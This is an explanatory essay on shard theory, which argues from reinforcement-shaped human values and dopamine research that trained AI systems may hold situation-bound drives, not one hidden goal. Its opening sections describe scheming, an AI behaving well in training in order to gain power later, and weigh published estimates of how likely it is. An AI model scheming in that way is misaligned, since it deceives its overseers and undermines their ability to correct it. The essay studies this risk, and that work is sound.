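# Human Values as Evidence About AI Goals: The Argument From Reinforced, Situation-Bound Drives

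## What is the argument from human values to AI goals?

The argument from human values to AI goals belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. According to its proponents, simple reward circuits in the human brain strengthen whatever thoughts and actions came just before something good happened. Over the years, they argue, this gives a person many separate drives rather than one built-in objective, and most of these drives are inactive until the right situation arises. Because engineers also use reward to train neural networks, the proponents expect a trained network to develop a similar mix of situational values. Some go further and treat "the AI's goal" as a way of summarising its behaviour.

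If this argument is right, there is much less reason for the well-known fear that an advanced AI will pursue a single hidden aim in everything it does.

### Learning from reward, in a person and in a network

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short 2022 summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, a signal that a learning system uses to strengthen or weaken what it has just done. Some process in the brain picks out the thoughts that led to the smile, such as telling the joke or deciding to meet the friend, and makes them more likely to recur in similar situations. This strengthening is called reinforcement. It produces what the summary calls a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby.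 Proponents use "shard" to mean a contextual drive, a learned influence on decisions that is active mainly in situations like those in which reinforcement formed it. The person wants to see their friend, and doesn't have to want reward or even know that it exists in the brain.

Langosco and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play a video game in which the player collects a coin. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which determine its policy, the mapping from situations to actions (here, from what is on the screen to the network's next move). Training consists of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that raises the expected reward. In this game the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the network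 learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. The problem went away when the researchers placed the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of the training episodes.

So a learner trained with reward need not adopt reward as its goal. What it learns depends on what it was doing when the reward arrived. But the game supports only half of the argument. The network acquired something other than the intended aim, but always going right looks, if anything, more like a single goal than a collection of situation-bound drives.

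The fear at stake is scheming, which means behaving well in training as a strategy for gaining power later in pursuit of other goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, introduces it with human examples, such as a politician who professes to care deeply about a voter's pet issue and a job candidate who is "just so excited about widgets". He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs capable of it. His most basic reason is that behaving well in training may help an AI gain power, whatever it wants power for, so a very wide variety of goals would motivate good behaviour. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The two estimates do not concern exactly the same event, but they are still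 very far apart.

The argument uses human values as evidence that an AI's wants may switch on and off with the situation. Such an AI seems unlikely to have the patience that scheming takes. The politician is a reason for caution, because if the argument's proponents are right about people, his values also depend on the situation, and he still manages to scheme.

### The four steps and where they come from

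Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Human values come from simple reward circuits that reinforce contextual drives, and no single explicit objective lies behind them.
2. Training a neural network resembles this process in the respects that matter.
3. So trained networks will have diffuse, situational values.
4. So an AI's "goal" is a summary of its behaviour.

Overlapping groups of people wrote the texts behind these steps over about two years, so it is easy to attribute a claim to the wrong text.

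The claim about people comes from "The shard theory of human values", a 2022 post by Pope and Alex Turner, who was then a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI. The post argues for an account of how people come to have values and explicitly leaves the implications for AI to later work. Other posts in the same series (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022, *Shard Theory*) apply the idea to machines. One of these, "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment", makes the case for using humans as evidence. It opens the series, several posts before the theory itself.

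Others presented the theory as covering both people and neural networks from the start. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) describes a research programme on how reinforcement shapes the values of reinforcement learners in general, with predictions for "both RL models and humans" (RL is short for reinforcement learning). On that description, no inference from people to networks is needed, because both are instances of one theory. But this assumes that reinforcement shapes values similarly in both, which still has to be shown.

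Pope's most direct attempt to show this came a year later in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023), a reply to Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who considers disaster close to certain. Pope holds that the human brain and the leading AI systems work on similar principles. Each mostly learns a model of its environment by predicting what comes next, without labelled answers, and then uses a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct that knowledge. A language model does this predictive learning in pretraining, on a large body of text. The engineers were looking for whatever handled language well and mostly weren't trying to imitate the brain, yet they arrived at much the same method as evolution did. This suggests to Pope that few such methods exist.

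This is decent evidence about how to build a capable mind but weaker evidence about values, since two systems could learn to predict the world in the same way and still develop different goals, depending on what they were rewarded for and when.

Pope also has a practical reason for studying people. In a June 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment research, he compared the problem to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the visible surface better than a human copyist does, but the copyist repeats the process that made the original, and so may also reproduce features nobody thought to specify, such as the brushwork or the smell of the paint. Human values have many features that nobody knows how to specify, so Pope would like AI systems to form values, as far as possible, by the process that formed ours. This is a proposal for how developers should train AI, not evidence that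 ordinary training already works this way.

People disagree about whether AI training should be compared to a human lifetime. Yudkowsky prefers to compare it to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who care about many other things. Pope answers that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and reward circuits, not the values themselves, whereas gradient descent works directly on a network's values and thinking. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that the animals of one generation perform many billions of steps of learning in their lifetimes and that nearly all of what they learned dies with them, while the balance of inherited traits shifts only slightly. Ordinary AI training has no close parallel to this. If Pope is right, a single life is a better comparison than evolution, though that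 doesn't make it a good one.

The last step appears most plainly in Belrose and Pope's 2024 essay. They write that an AI "simply learns a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", and that people may or may not choose to interpret the result as having a goal. The wording is close to that of shard theory, but their case draws on other material, including network design and the work of philosophers of mind such as Daniel Dennett. The inference from scattered values to the absence of real goals is therefore partly a reconstruction. Turner, who proposed the original theory of human values with Pope, quoted the essay at length before it came out and called it excellent in Turner (2024), *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*.

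### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope named the two positions on that final step. Goal realism is the view that an AI's goals are real inner causes that come before its behaviour and explain it. Goal reductionism is the view that attributing a goal to an AI is a way of summarising patterns in its behaviour. In the case of the network that runs to the right, a realist would look for the goal that explains the running. A reductionist would say that the network runs right in levels like the ones it trained on, and that "it wants to reach the right-hand edge" is shorthand for that.

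The choice between realism and reductionism about goals matters because some people may infer, from the claim that most possible goals would lead to scheming, that training will probably produce one of those goals. A realist can at least try to reason this way, by treating the AI's goal as something training draws from a vast pool. For a reductionist, training doesn't draw a goal from a pool, and what the AI is like depends only on the behaviour that training favours.

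Both labels come from critics of realism, and few people fit the realist one perfectly. Belrose and Pope illustrate realism with Carlsmith's description of a "goal slot" whose contents one could swap without changing the rest of the machine. But Carlsmith was describing how *some* analyses treat goals, and his own report has a section on "clean" and "messy" ways of being goal-directed. The dispute over counting goals also continues. In May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety* concluded, less harshly than Belrose and Pope, that the odds depend heavily on which space of possibilities one counts over, but that a count can still give some evidence.

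### When one case is evidence about another

The argument moves from people to networks by analogy. Such an argument starts from known resemblances between two things and concludes that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. Judging it by counting the resemblances doesn't work, because they may have nothing to do with the further feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who in 1785 thought it not unreasonable to suppose that the other planets have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis like Earth, and several have moons. These resemblances were real, but nobody had shown that they were what produced life on Earth.

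The strength of an analogy depends on how the shared features are connected to the result. The encyclopedia sets out the philosopher Paul Bartha's account, which has two requirements. First, in the known case, there must be a clear link between the shared features and the further feature we want to infer in the new case. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. Pietsch argues in *A causal approach to analogy* that a predictive analogy holds if the differences between the two cases are causally irrelevant to the outcome.

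An analogy that has been useful for years can fail if the two things compared turn out to differ in a central respect. Scientists once successfully modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid, but later found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The philosopher Mary Hesse held that this discovery made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

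An analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation, or it can make the idea probable. The human case easily does the first, because people and networks both learn partly from reward. It would have to do the second to justify lowering anyone's estimate of scheming by a large factor. Belrose and Pope, though, reach their 0.1% estimate mostly by attacking the arguments for scheming, and rely little on the human case.

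### What each step has to show

The claim about people requires both that human values are scattered and that reinforcement scattered them. If the genome instead supplies a large part of what people care about, evolution may have produced the scatter, and a network that starts from random parameters has no counterpart to that inheritance. If people also form explicit long-range goals and organise their lives around them, the human case is evidence that AIs may do the same.

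Pietsch's test applies to the claimed resemblance between brains and network training. Brains and networks differ in countless ways, most of which will not matter. The relevant differences are those that affect whether reward produces many local drives or a few general ones. One possible example is that a language model, unlike a baby, has read a vast amount about goals and plans before it receives its first reward.

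Researchers can test directly whether trained networks have situational values. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, and then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Where good measurements of AI systems exist, they should count for more than any inference from people.

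Goal reductionism does not follow from scattered values, so it needs a separate argument. A friendship-shard is supposed to influence what someone decides, which makes it an inner cause of behaviour, and a person could accept many such causes in an AI and still be a realist about each of them. Scattered values would still matter for scheming. Carlsmith points out that if a model's goals are a tangle of local heuristics and impulses, training may keep changing them after the model has begun to scheme, and a scheme meant to protect those goals would then fail.

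## How could simple rewards grow into human values?

In a September 2022 post, Pope and Turner try to explain how a brain with simple reward circuits, such as one that detects sugar on the tongue, could come to care about justice without an inborn list of values. They make some assumptions about the brain, describe how one small value might form in a baby, and argue that repeating this process would produce the inconsistent values of adults. They present the story of the baby as speculation.

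### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out locally random. Genes fix the overall layout, but experience sets most of the fine wiring.
2. The brain learns by self-supervised prediction. It constantly guesses what it is about to see, feel or think, and adjusts itself when the guess is wrong.
3. The brain also learns by reinforcement. Hard-wired circuits deliver the reward, for simple things such as sugar.

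Turner also argues that genes could not directly specify values in a brain like this, but that claim fits poorly with evidence from behaviour genetics.

When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, went through these assumptions with Pope in 2023, Pope softened the claim about randomness. He said that genes do specify the circuits that keep the heart beating, and probably the ones that pull a hand back from pain. Babies' eyes also tend to follow faces. A baby who looks at faces more will learn more about them, which affects the values she is likely to form, even though this bias is neither reward nor prediction.

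Pope also brought up an experiment that is harder to explain this way. Researchers sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although they had only had unpleasant experiences with it. Pope proposes an explanation based on the work of Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind. In this explanation, rats have an inborn predictor for the taste of salt, which learns over a rat's life which things go with that taste. When the body runs short of salt, an inborn rule makes those things attractive.

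Filan objected that this no longer sounds like reward strengthening whatever came before it. Pope didn't see a great difference, but Filan seems right. No history of reward could have taught the rats to seek out that sprayer, so at least some drives must come from inborn rules that use what the animal has learned. Pope thinks these rules are fairly simple and mostly serve needs that an animal can't safely learn to meet by trial and error. For example, a rat short of salt would probably die before it learned from experience what would help.

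### A baby and a pouch of juice

Suppose a baby waves her arms and happens to get some juice into her mouth. A hard-wired circuit detects the sugar and delivers reward, and her brain strengthens what it was doing just before. This requires credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier computations to change after a reward. It can be very crude. David Udell, in his overview *Shard Theory*, suggests that the brain might strengthen everything that was going on in the last 30 seconds and wasn't going on before that. This would also strengthen plenty of irrelevant twitches, but twitches don't reliably lead to juice, so over many sips they would gain little, while reaching for a visible pouch would gain a lot. The baby ends up with something close to a reflex to grab juice and drink it when it is in front of her.

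Meanwhile, prediction is giving her a world model, a learned picture of how things are and what will follow from her actions. She can now represent juice she can't see. One day the pouch is behind her and she happens to turn around. The reflex takes over and she gets her reward. Turning around also came before the reward, so her brain strengthens that action in situations where she believes the juice is behind her. Her behavior can now be triggered by a belief about juice as well as by the sight of it.

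Over time the baby collects many of these small dispositions. Pope and Turner call this collection her juice-shard, and they define a value as a contextual influence on decisions. By this definition, a baby can value juice without having a number in her head for how good it is, or any general opinion about it. She only needs dispositions that push her towards juice in situations like those where she got it before.

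The baby then learns to plan in a crude way. She can already predict what her movements will do, because her brain is constantly trained to predict. A disposition such as "if this movement will bring the juice into view, make it" uses those predictions, and reward strengthens it like any other. Pope and Turner therefore don't have to assume an inborn planner with a built-in goal.

Other drives are growing at the same time, and they conflict. A baby who turns towards the juice, then back towards a friendly adult, then towards the juice again gets neither, so reinforcement should favour planning that settles on one option. Pope and Turner find it useful to think of this conflict as "bidding". When the juice drive is active, it makes the baby more likely to choose plans it expects to end in juice, and perhaps less likely to choose other plans. The drive for company does the same for plans that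 end with the adult. "Bidding" here means only that several influences act on one choice, with strengths that depend on the situation.

The theory has no rule for how strong each bid is or how the brain combines them. That is acceptable in a sketch, but it makes the theory easy to fit to almost any choice, because one can always suppose that the drive behind the winning plan made the stronger bid.

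In the AXRP interview, Pope said that values also affect which plans a person thinks of. Someone who wants their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters bringing her out, but not of an explosion, which might also get her out.

As the child grows up, some of her drives may come to include plans about her other drives. Udell imagines someone who dislikes their own egotism and turns down a place at their top choice of law school. The salary would help with nearly everything else they want, but they expect life among ambitious lawyers to reinforce the egotism. This choice makes sense if experience can strengthen one drive at the expense of the others, and the others currently outweigh it. A person with one fixed set of preferences would have no reason to worry about turning into someone else.

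### Why the baby wants juice and not reward

In "Reward is not the optimization target", another post in the *Shard Theory* series, Turner argues that we shouldn't expect the baby to end up wanting reward, even though reward did all the training. The thoughts that reward strengthened were about pouches and where to turn, not about her reward circuits, which she didn't know she had. On AXRP, Pope compared reward to a chisel that shapes values without itself being valued.

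It is less obvious why she would want juice rather than the taste of sweetness, which accompanied the reward every time. The theory allows both, though its proponents expect most drives to attach to things in the world model. One reason to agree is that a belief about where the juice is can guide her to it, whereas she tastes the sweetness only once she drinks.

Now suppose that someone offers her, as an adult, a device that stimulates her reward circuits directly. She understands that it would deliver more reward than anything else in her life. But she judges the offer with the drives she already has, which formed around things like friends, food and work. She foresees that she would neglect all of these if she accepted, so nearly all her drives weigh against it. She has never had such stimulation, so she has no drive to seek it. Pope and Turner infer that most people would refuse. Udell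 gives much the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin, even though they know how strongly it acts on the reward circuits.

Rats, on the other hand, have accepted direct stimulation of the brain. Rishika Bose's *Shard Theory* (2024), which assesses the theory against psychology and neuroscience, describes how a researcher called Milner put an electrode in the wrong part of a rat's brain. Rats with electrodes there would press a lever for the current until they were exhausted, and ignored food even when they were starving. This damages the theory less than it seems to, because the rats had already felt the current, which would strengthen lever-pressing like any other rewarded act, and presumably they couldn't foresee where it would lead.

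But if that is the explanation, people refuse only because they can see ahead and haven't tried it yet. Addiction, which Bose also discusses, shows how weak a person's other drives can be once a drug has reinforced its own use. So the argument doesn't establish that a learner will never come to want the reward that trained it.

### Puzzles of human behaviour

Pope and Turner use the theory to explain, for example, why people will go to great trouble for a stranger in danger in front of them but do very little for strangers in equal danger far away. Someone with a single general aim of reducing suffering would not make this distinction. But if people came to value helping through reinforcement, that reinforcement mostly happened when they helped people they could see and hear, and reading a statistic about another continent has little in common with those situations.

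They treat obedience similarly. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, many ordinary volunteers followed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. The volunteers presumably had no general wish to hurt anyone, but they were facing a confident man in a lab coat, and most had grown up earning approval for obeying teachers and doctors. On Pope and Turner's account, the situation strongly activated drives to defer.

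Another example is a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. Pope and Turner say that seeing sweets activates a drive that is otherwise weak, and that her other drives, which are stronger while she is still at the vegetables, lead her to avoid the sight. If she gave sweets and health fixed weights, she could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. In the AXRP interview, Pope gave the same explanation for why people hide Oreos from themselves.

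Pope and Turner also give an example about money. Offered $500 today or $505 tomorrow, people tend to take the $500. Offered $500 in 365 days or $505 in 366 days, they tend to wait for the $505. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate wouldn't switch. If each day of delay multiplies the value of a sum by a factor *d*, this person takes the $500 today only if 500 is more than 505 × *d*. A year out, the comparison is between 500 × *d*^365 and 505 × *d*^366. Dividing both sides by *d*^365 gives the same comparison as before, so this person would again choose the $500. Pope and Turner explain the switch by proposing that money available now activates drives for immediate gratification, while money a year away doesn't.

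The money example has a simpler explanation. *Sunk Cost*, a 2012 paper on pigeons by Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, mentions evidence that the value of a reward falls with delay along a hyperbola. In the standard version, the value is the amount divided by 1 + *kt*, where *t* is the delay in days and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.02, $505 tomorrow is worth about $495 today, so a person prefers $500 today. If both payments are moved back a year, the $500 is worth about $60.20 and the $505 about $60.70, so the person prefers the larger sum. A single curve produces the reversal without separate drives. The sweets aisle is better evidence for shard theory, because the sight of the sweets changes the choice while the delay hardly changes.

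### Sunflowers and pigeons

All of these oddities were well known before anyone proposed shard theory. Udell himself speaks of "retrodictions", and a theory with many drives of adjustable strength may be able to retrodict anything. Pope and Turner respond with an invented example. Suppose that people reliably become timid and easier to sell things to when they are surrounded by tall sunflowers. Shard theory could explain this only if people had a history of being rewarded for timidity around sunflowers. They have no such history, so the theory can't explain the claim, and it shouldn't be able to, because the claim is false.

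The theory does rule something out, but Pope and Turner knew that the claim was false before they looked for the history. If it had been true, a theorist might have explained it by saying that children are often rewarded for deferring to adults, and that sunflowers tower over adults much as adults tower over children. A real prediction would require knowing which of a person's actions had been rewarded, and in what situations, before seeing how that person behaves. Nobody has such a record for a human being, though experimenters keep them for pigeons.

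Sunk costs can lead people to continue an activity because of what they have already put into it. Pope and Turner suggest that this happens because the drives behind the current activity are already active, which gives them an advantage, and because a concrete activity triggers drives more easily than an imagined alternative. They concede that a result from pigeons doesn't fit this explanation.

Research on pigeons gives Pope and Turner mixed support. Pattison and colleagues trained eight birds to peck one colour 30 times for food, or another colour 15 times. After a bird had pecked the 30-peck colour between 5 and 25 times, it could either finish or switch to the other colour and peck 15 times. When both options required 15 more pecks, the birds stayed about 71% of the time. When staying required 20 more pecks and switching 15, they still stayed about 44% of the time. The researchers then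 let the same birds choose without having pecked either colour first. In the first session, the birds picked the old 30-peck colour only about 26% of the time, though this rose to about 62% with practice. The initial bias towards finishing therefore seems to come from having started, much as Pope and Turner would expect.

Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012), in *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, let pigeons quit a bad trial. In one condition, a key delivered a reward after 10 pecks half of the time, and otherwise after 40, 80 or 160, while a single peck on another key started a new trial. A bird that always persisted needed 45 pecks per reward on average, and a bird that quit after ten unrewarded pecks needed 21. All four pigeons persisted in this condition at first. After training in which quitting was far better, they quit consistently, even back in the original condition. In a further experiment,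 they quit at about the best moment. Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016), in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, found that their pigeons committed the sunk cost fallacy only if they had previously received food after putting work into the more laborious option.

What had brought these birds food in the past strongly affected their behavior, and this is the claim shard theory depends on most. The evidence gives less support to the theory's specific explanation of sunk costs. Macaskill and Hackenberg's birds were also in the middle of a task, presumably with the relevant drive active, but they abandoned it once their training had taught them to.

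### What the authors leave out

Pope and Turner's post leaves aside moral reflection, imitation, culture and learned reinforcers. A learned reinforcer is something that becomes rewarding because it has come before other rewards. For example, if a dog trainer makes a certain sound before each treat, the sound eventually works as a reward by itself. Pope included learned reinforcers when he described the theory on AXRP, and the theory can hardly work without them. The $500 example depends on them, since no inborn circuit responds to banknotes.

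He also said that people learn to assess their own thoughts, so someone who notices they are thinking rudely may steer away from it without any outside reward. This makes it much easier to see how rewards like sugar and smiles could lead to a conscience, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If the situation that activates a drive and the reward can both be states of mind, an observer may not be able to check either.

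Udell suggests that moral reflection is in effect a negotiation among a person's drives. Each drive applies only in certain situations, so they look for a common rule that gives each what it needs there and leave open what the rule implies elsewhere. This resembles what moral philosophers do when they test a principle against their intuitions about cases. It fits less well with people who follow a principle even when it conflicts with their intuitions. Filan told Pope that he is a vegan who likes the taste of meat and turns down dishes on a menu for abstract reasons. Pope replied that this is unusual, and suggested that people learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which can extend moral concern to animals. That may be right, but a preference for symmetry that applies to every subject is much more general than a drive to grab juice.

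Udell also acknowledges a problem that he thinks might falsify the theory. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older. They may realise years later that something was a bad idea and change their ways, although nothing has punished them since. If inborn circuits do the credit assignment and have no access to what a person understands, growing wiser shouldn't improve credit assignment. He suggests that people may learn to control which thoughts their brains train on, but he calls this underexplained.

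Shard theory's most serious omission may be imitation and culture. Bose points out that conditioning, the kind of learning the theory describes, is only one of several. Babies imitate from very early on, and she thinks most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. A defender could reply that reward taught children to imitate and listen. Even then, much of the content of their values would come from the people around them, and we could learn little about it from the children's reward circuits.

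Some readers also complained that the true parts of the theory weren't new. The idea that the brain is a prediction machine was already well established as predictive processing, and others had described the mind as a collection of competing parts. CHAI presented the theory as starting from predictive processing and reinforcement learning. The bidding also has a precedent in research on the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Separate regions of the lamprey's brain handle actions such as fleeing or tracking prey. Each region sends a signal whose strength depends on the circumstances, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest signal through.

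Neuroscientists have arrived at a similar picture for their own reasons, which is encouraging. But evidence for the parts Pope and Turner borrowed doesn't automatically support what they added. A lamprey would choose between its competing impulses in the same way even if they were all inborn.

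## Does reward in the brain build drives tied to situations?

Pope and Turner's account of human values depends on the claims that the brain learns by reinforcement and that what it learns stays tied to the situations where the learning happened. The brain could learn by reinforcement without tying what it learns to those situations. For example, a baby whose brain strengthens whatever leads to juice might develop a taste for sweet things that is the same in every situation.

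There is very good evidence that something like reinforcement happens in the brain, although neuroscientists disagree about how it works. The evidence that the resulting drives are tied to situations is more mixed.

### Learning from errors in prediction

Most neuroscientists would amend the story of the baby, in which reward strengthens whatever came just before it. They think learning depends on the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it expected before. On this view, an animal learns nothing from a reward it fully expected.

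One reason to believe this is an effect called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats. A rat first learns that a light always comes before food. An experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, and food still follows. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound. If reward strengthened everything that preceded it, the rat should respond to the sound too. The usual explanation is that the rat already expected food because of the light, so there was no prediction error to learn from.

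The standard formula for the error comes from work by the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in the 1980s:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the error and r is the reward just received. V(now) is the total future reward the learner expected from the situation it was in, and V(next) is the total it expects from the situation it has just reached. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then multiplies δ by a learning rate and adds the result to V(now).

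For example, suppose a bell comes before one unit of juice, the animal expects nothing after the juice, and the learning rate is 0.5. The bell's value starts at 0. When the juice first arrives, the error is 1, which raises the bell's value to 0.5. The second time, the error is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. The third time, the error is 0.25 and the value rises to 0.875. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the bell's value drops to about 0.44.

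The bell also produces an error. The animal expects nothing just before an unexpected bell and 0.875 just after it. If γ is 1, the error is 0 + 0.875 − 0 = 0.875, although no juice has arrived yet. The bell can therefore strengthen whatever the animal was doing before it rang. This is how the formula handles learned reinforcers, like the dog trainer's sound.

### Dopamine neurons in monkeys and rats

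Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that the brain computes an error much like this one. They based this on recordings of single neurons in monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections change in many other parts of the brain.

In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. This is the same pattern as in the bell example.

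Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded this way. They also responded similarly to a small piece of apple and a drop of juice, as one would expect if the signal reflects how good something is, regardless of what it is.

But recordings can't establish that the bursts cause learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this by creating a prediction error where there would normally be none. They used rats genetically modified so that light delivered into the brain through an optical fibre would switch on dopamine neurons.

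Over about two weeks, the rats learned that they could get sugar water from a port while a certain sound played. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. Because the rats already expected the sugar, they should have learned little about the light. In one group, the researchers activated the dopamine neurons for a second each time the sugar arrived. When these rats later saw the flashing light alone, they spent more time at the port than two control groups, one that had received the same stimulation at other times and one that lacked the modification. The difference was clear on the first test trial but faded over the next two, perhaps because sugar no longer followed the light.

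The researchers also tried to offset the disappointment of a missing reward. They trained rats to expect sugar after a sound, then gave them plain water or nothing while activating their dopamine neurons when the sugar was due. These rats kept visiting the port much more than the controls did, and some of the difference remained the next day, without stimulation. Their behaviour still declined from its old level, though, so other circuits may also help an animal give up.

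This is unusually direct evidence for reinforcement, because a well-timed burst of dopamine was enough to change what a rat did a day later. It is less clear that the burst made the rat *value* anything more. In a further test, Steinberg and colleagues activated the dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two flavours of sugar water that they liked equally, and afterwards the rats still liked both equally. A simple reading of shard theory would have predicted a drive towards the flavour paired with the activation.

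### Is dopamine really an error signal?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, think the standard prediction-error theory is wrong. To compare it with their own theory, they ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories predicted different results.

The simplest test used mice that had never been in an experiment. The mice received drops of sugar water at random moments, about 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the first drops should have produced the biggest response, since the mice had no reason to expect them, and the response should then have shrunk a little as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response didn't grow just because they were slow to discover that they liked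 sugar.

In another test, one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted sugar. When the second cue came, the researchers suppressed the mice's dopamine neurons until the sugar arrived. All the mice learned the task, although the standard theory implies that they should have failed.

Jeong and colleagues propose that when something important happens, an animal learns by, in effect, searching its memory for earlier events that preceded it more often than chance would explain. In their theory, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. This kind of learning can also produce blocking and the results from the monkeys, so ordinary experiments can't easily tell the two theories apart.

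If this is right, most of shard theory's account survives without its formula, because things that reliably come before reward still gain influence over behaviour. The theory might even be stronger, since a brain that compares how often twitches precede juice with how often they happen overall would depend less on luck than one that uses Udell's crude credit assignment. But that looks more like working out what causes juice than blindly reinforcing whatever came before it.

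The dispute remains unresolved. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) describes mice that received extra rewards after learning that a cue predicts a reward. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second cue preceded the extra rewards, neither changed. On the causal account, both kinds of extra reward should have weakened the link, since in both cases many rewards came without the original cue. A prediction-error model could fit the results if it also represented the time between trials. Jeong and colleagues had already objected to this kind of adjustment. They admit that some version of the error theory might fit their own data, because theorists are free to assume that an animal divides up time in any way.

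Another result suggests that we could learn little about the strength of someone's drives from even a complete count of their rewards, unless we also knew the timing. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone predicts sugar water. The mice needed about 94 trials to learn this when trials were a minute apart, but only about nine when they were ten minutes apart. Both groups took roughly the same total time, so nine out of ten of the closely spaced rewards apparently added nothing.

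### Repetition without reward

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a different dopamine signal that matters more for shard theory. Mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to choose the left or right port to get a reward. In the ventral striatum, a region deep in the front of the brain, dopamine behaved much like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, further back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to reward.

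This movement signal was largest when the movement was hard to predict from the sound. It shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal. The researchers call it an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action.

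To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice set off to choose a port, on trials where the sound favoured one particular side. Over the session, the mice became biased towards that side. The same stimulation had no such effect when mice chose freely between ports, presumably because there was no sound to link the action to. Stimulating the ventral striatum during free choice did make mice favour the port paired with stimulation.

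One dopamine signal seems to teach animals to repeat what they did last time in the same situation, whether or not it was any good. But in the researchers' computer model, a learner with only this signal kept choosing at random, because it repeated its own random choices. A learner with both this signal and the reward signal learned faster than one with only the reward signal. The two signals also played different roles in the mice. Silencing neurons in the tail made no significant difference early in training, but had a growing effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

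This supports the claim that drives are situational, because the brain stores a link between a particular sound and a particular movement. But it weakens the claim that reward explains them, because repetition can strengthen a habit after reward has started it. A person's habits may therefore reflect what they have often done as well as what was rewarded. The habits may also last. Greenstreet and colleagues note that links between stimuli and actions in the corresponding part of the monkey brain survive for more than 100 days without reinforcement.

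Other experiments suggest that dopamine also helps to build the animal's world model. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats that were learning to predict neutral cues. Dopamine tracked errors in those predictions even though the cues had no value to the rats. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events go together. The rats learned what followed the cues, but the cues didn't become valuable in themselves.

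Pope and Turner treat prediction and reinforcement as separate processes, with reinforcement building on what the brain has already learned through prediction. If dopamine serves both, some of what looks like a drive getting stronger may be the animal learning more about how things are connected. How the animal uses that knowledge could depend on what it needs at the time.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, think the field is probably moving toward a new framework that will either greatly improve the standard one or replace it. They also point out that dopamine signals resembling reward prediction errors are among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Shard theory is compatible with either outcome, because it requires that rewards change what animals later do, which nobody in this dispute denies.

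### Old lessons in new places

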